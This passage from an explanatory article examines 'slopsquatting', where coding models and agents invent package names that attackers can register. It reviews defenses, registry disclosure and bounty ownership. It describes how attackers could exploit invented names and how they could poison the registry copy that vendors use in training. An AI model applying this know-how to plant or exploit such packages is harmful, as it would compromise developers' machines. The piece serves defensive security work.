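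- **Real packages that are wrong for the job.** A model that was about to invent a name has to finish with a listed one, which might be unrelated or a lookalike. The researchers counted how many packages the models recommended but did not check whether they suited the task.
- **Malware that is already listed.** If an attacker registers a name before someone copies the index, PackMonitor allows it.

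Updating the list more often lets in new packages sooner, including any that attackers have just published. PackMonitor also lets a company supply its own list of approved packages. Attackers could then not get a package onto the list just by uploading it to PyPI, but someone would have to approve every addition.

PackMonitor has to change the scores while the model generates text, so it suits whoever runs the model. A company that builds an agent on another company's model usually cannot change those scores.

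### Giving the model better information

An agent maker can still change what the model reads. Djire and colleagues tested seven defenses that need no retraining, and the best on average was retrieval. It searches the registry for five relevant packages and adds them to the prompt. These are the average rates of invented names for the eight small models in the study:

| Language | No defense | With retrieval |
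|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% |

Retrieval made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript. The researchers suspect their npm index or the way they searched it, so the result may be due more to their setup than to JavaScript. Even so, an agent maker could add retrieval as a defense and unknowingly make the problem worse.

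Asking the models to check and correct their own answers lowered the overall average from 29.7% to 25.6%. Always choosing the most probable word fragment did at least as well and takes no extra rounds. One of the more elaborate methods, which compares the model's early and late layers, raised the average to 38.0%.

None of the defenses worked reliably when the prompt itself named a package that doesn't exist. Without a defense, 47% to 93% of the recommended names were invented, depending on the model and language. With the best defense for each combination, the range was still 11% to 87%. Agents could realistically face this problem, because they may pick up an invented name from a skill or a company's documentation.

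### What coding agents do on their own

In a Trend Micro report also titled *Slopsquatting*, Park (2025) gave eleven models 100 web development tasks. Most answers contained no invented packages, but tasks that asked for several new libraries sometimes produced two to four. Park then ran the ten worst tasks by hand on Claude Code, Codex and a version of Cursor with extra tools for searching documentation and the web. Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many names as the models had, and Cursor invented even fewer, but still some.

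The halving is weak evidence that agents solve the problem. Park chose the ten tasks with the worst earlier results, and results selected that way tend to improve on a second attempt even if nothing else has changed. Some tasks also required libraries that don't exist, because a model had written the tasks. For one of these, Codex listed five packages. Four were missing from PyPI, and all four came from the task's wording. The models also dated from spring 2025 or earlier.

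Cursor's extra tools searched documentation and web pages, not PyPI itself, though Park describes them as checking names against a live index. The missing PyPI check probably explains why Cursor once listed an npm plugin's name as a Python package. A direct lookup on PyPI would have caught every name Park counted, because Park counted names that were not on PyPI.

### Why checking that a package exists is not enough

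An agent can easily look up a package name just before it runs an install command, but a lookup at that point prevents almost no harm. If the package doesn't exist, pip will fail anyway, and if an attacker has registered the name, the lookup succeeds and the agent installs the attacker's package. Park warns that this check can give developers a false sense of security.

The lookup is more useful earlier, when a model writes a name into a project file, a skill or a set of instructions, because an invented name caught then won't sit in the file until someone registers it.

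Half of the flags raised by Raj and Sahu's detector were for names already on PyPI, so a simple existence check would approve all of those packages, including any that were malicious. Raj and Sahu call them squats or low-quality lookalikes, but they did not inspect all of them, and one belongs to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The result therefore doesn't show that half of invented names lead to malicious packages.

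A better check looks at a package's history. The detector used ten features, but a simple rule using only two of them, the number of maintainers listed on PyPI and whether the package linked to GitHub, was as accurate as the trained classifier. However, an attacker could add a GitHub link in a minute, and the researchers did not test whether attackers could fool the detector. Genuine new packages may also look suspicious for months.

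Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, examined other package details, including age, number of releases and named author. In 1,734 Python samples from six models, checking these details raised ten flags that a registry lookup had not.

All ten flags came from two packages, and the researchers do not claim that either is malicious. Neither was in the OSV database of known malware. The system gave each about a 30% chance of being a problem, which justifies a closer look but not blocking the package. Hillah and colleagues report that the difference from a plain lookup is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the ten flags aren't independent findings. We therefore can't tell from this study how many real attacks such a check would catch.

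History checks are still the more promising approach, because they can work after an attacker has registered the name. In the near miss at Softjourn, the repository's age and low download count showed that the package was suspect. An agent could look up the same two facts and ask its user before installing a package.

### When the registry misleads the defense

Adaptive unlearning, PackMonitor and retrieval all rely on the registry to determine which packages are real. If an attacker registers `placeholder-pdf-tables` the day before a vendor makes a new copy of PyPI's index, PackMonitor would permit the name and retrieval might add it to the prompt. Adaptive unlearning would train the model to recommend it.

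Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning. They warn that it goes unnoticed because nothing in the training process distinguishes an attacker's package from a legitimate one. They say vendors should train only on an audited copy of the registry.

Churilov's registration figures suggest that this is possible but uncommon, since people registered only about 1% of the invented names. But an attacker would choose names that models produce often, so a few registrations could affect many answers.

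Registries can cause the same confusion when they try to protect users. npm puts placeholders under the names of removed malware. A simple lookup finds these placeholders, so unlearning based on that lookup could teach the model to recommend them. The user would be safe, but the model would keep making the mistake. A name that PyPI prohibits is not in the index, so a lookup still correctly finds no package.

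Vendors could partly solve this by comparing dates, as Churilov did when counting invented names. A vendor could search its own records for when its model started recommending a name, and treat any package that appeared under that name later as suspect until someone had checked it.

### What registries can block

A registry can make a name unavailable to everyone, which protects the users of every model at once. The 88 PyPI names that all five models in Churilov's study invented accounted for 39% of all invented mentions. A registry could easily block those 88 names, but it could not block every invented name in advance, because the other 61% of mentions are spread over almost 2,200 names and different questions would produce different ones.

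When Churilov reported the older list of shared names in April 2026, PyPI's security team replied that 41 of them could still be registered under its existing rules. Those rules prohibit some names and treat certain variant spellings as the same name. The list had at least 109 PyPI names, so the rules had apparently made most of them unavailable. However, the list still contained the errors that Churilov later corrected, so PyPI may have blocked a smaller share of the genuinely invented names. Churilov does not report whether PyPI later blocked the 41.

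Socket reviewed the 18 npm names and found that attackers could not exploit six of them. Four were in Ember's namespace, one was a real package and one was an npm placeholder. Socket could not reserve the other 12 because it is a security company and doesn't run npm.

npm itself was harder to reach. Its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support portal sent people with registry problems to a bug bounty program, which Churilov considered unsuitable for an academic disclosure. Churilov therefore doesn't seem to have delivered the list to anyone who could reserve the 12 names. They came up so rarely that this probably did little harm, but the next researcher might have a more dangerous list.

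Registries could also use their logs of failed requests. If hundreds of machines a day requested a missing package from PyPI, and a new account then uploaded one with that name, PyPI could hold the upload until a person had reviewed it.

The logs would also contain typing errors and the names of private packages, but PyPI wouldn't need to know why people requested a name, because any name that many machines request is dangerous if an attacker registers it. PyPI would have to keep the list secret, since attackers would want it too. Nobody seems to have published a test of this idea.

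### What users can do

Developers can review every package a model suggests, as Softjourn requires. This works if the reviewer checks who published the package and when, not just whether it exists. But it takes time, and people who use an agent to avoid reading code are unlikely to do it consistently.

Some package managers can refuse to install anything published in the last few days. This delay gives registries and security companies time to find malware, and it would have blocked the package in the Softjourn case while it was only a few days old. But a slopsquatter can wait, so the delay protects people only if somebody detects the malware before the delay ends. In Churilov's study, about half of the registered names were taken by late July. By November those packages were more than three months old, and a one-week delay would no longer have stopped anyone from installing them.

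A lock file records the exact version of every package in a project, so that later installations fetch the same ones. This keeps unexpected packages and versions off a build server that installs only what the file lists. It does little when an agent adds an attacker's package to the project, because the lock file records that package like any other. However, a human reviewer can see the change to the file and question it, and a scanner can compare the project's packages with the OSV database. Hillah and colleagues point out that such a scanner finds a malicious package only after someone has identified it and added it to the database.

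Park recommends installing AI-suggested packages in an isolated environment that can connect only to approved addresses. Malware there has fewer files to steal and fewer ways to send them out. This is the only one of these measures that still helps if nobody has recognized the package as malicious.

### Who should own which fix

The vendors are right that nobody can yet stop a model from inventing names entirely. The best unlearning result still left a rate of 2.6%, and PackMonitor's rate of zero applies to only one kind of command. But an attack also needs a name that the attacker can register, an installer that accepts the package, and a machine with something worth stealing. Other people can block an attack at any of these points without changing the model, so the vulnerability may be fixable even if models keep inventing names.

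Different bounty programs could sensibly own different parts:

- **The agent maker** should own reports that its agent chose a brand-new package by itself and installed it without asking. Its engineers can add a history check and a confirmation step in ordinary code, and a reviewer can test whether they work. This is the best fit for a bounty.
- **The model developer** should collect individual invented names through its feedback channel, where they can feed into training. A bounty makes more sense for a failure in a specific protection, such as a way around a package filter, or for evidence that attackers have poisoned the package list used in training.
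- **The registry** should accept reports of frequently invented names that are still open to registration. It doesn't need to pay for each one, which would invite bulk submissions, but it does need someone to receive them. It could pay for ways around its blocking rules.
- **A company that publishes installation instructions** should own reports of unclaimed names in its own documentation. It can correct the page the same day, and its customers are the ones at risk.

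Responsibility is harder to assign when a chatbot only suggests a command, since the user decides whether to run it. The chatbot's maker could still look up the package's age and show a warning beside the command. If the product already promises such a check, a report that the check fails describes an ordinary bug. Otherwise, a report that the check is missing is a request for a new safety feature, and the vendor has a better case for sending it to the product team.
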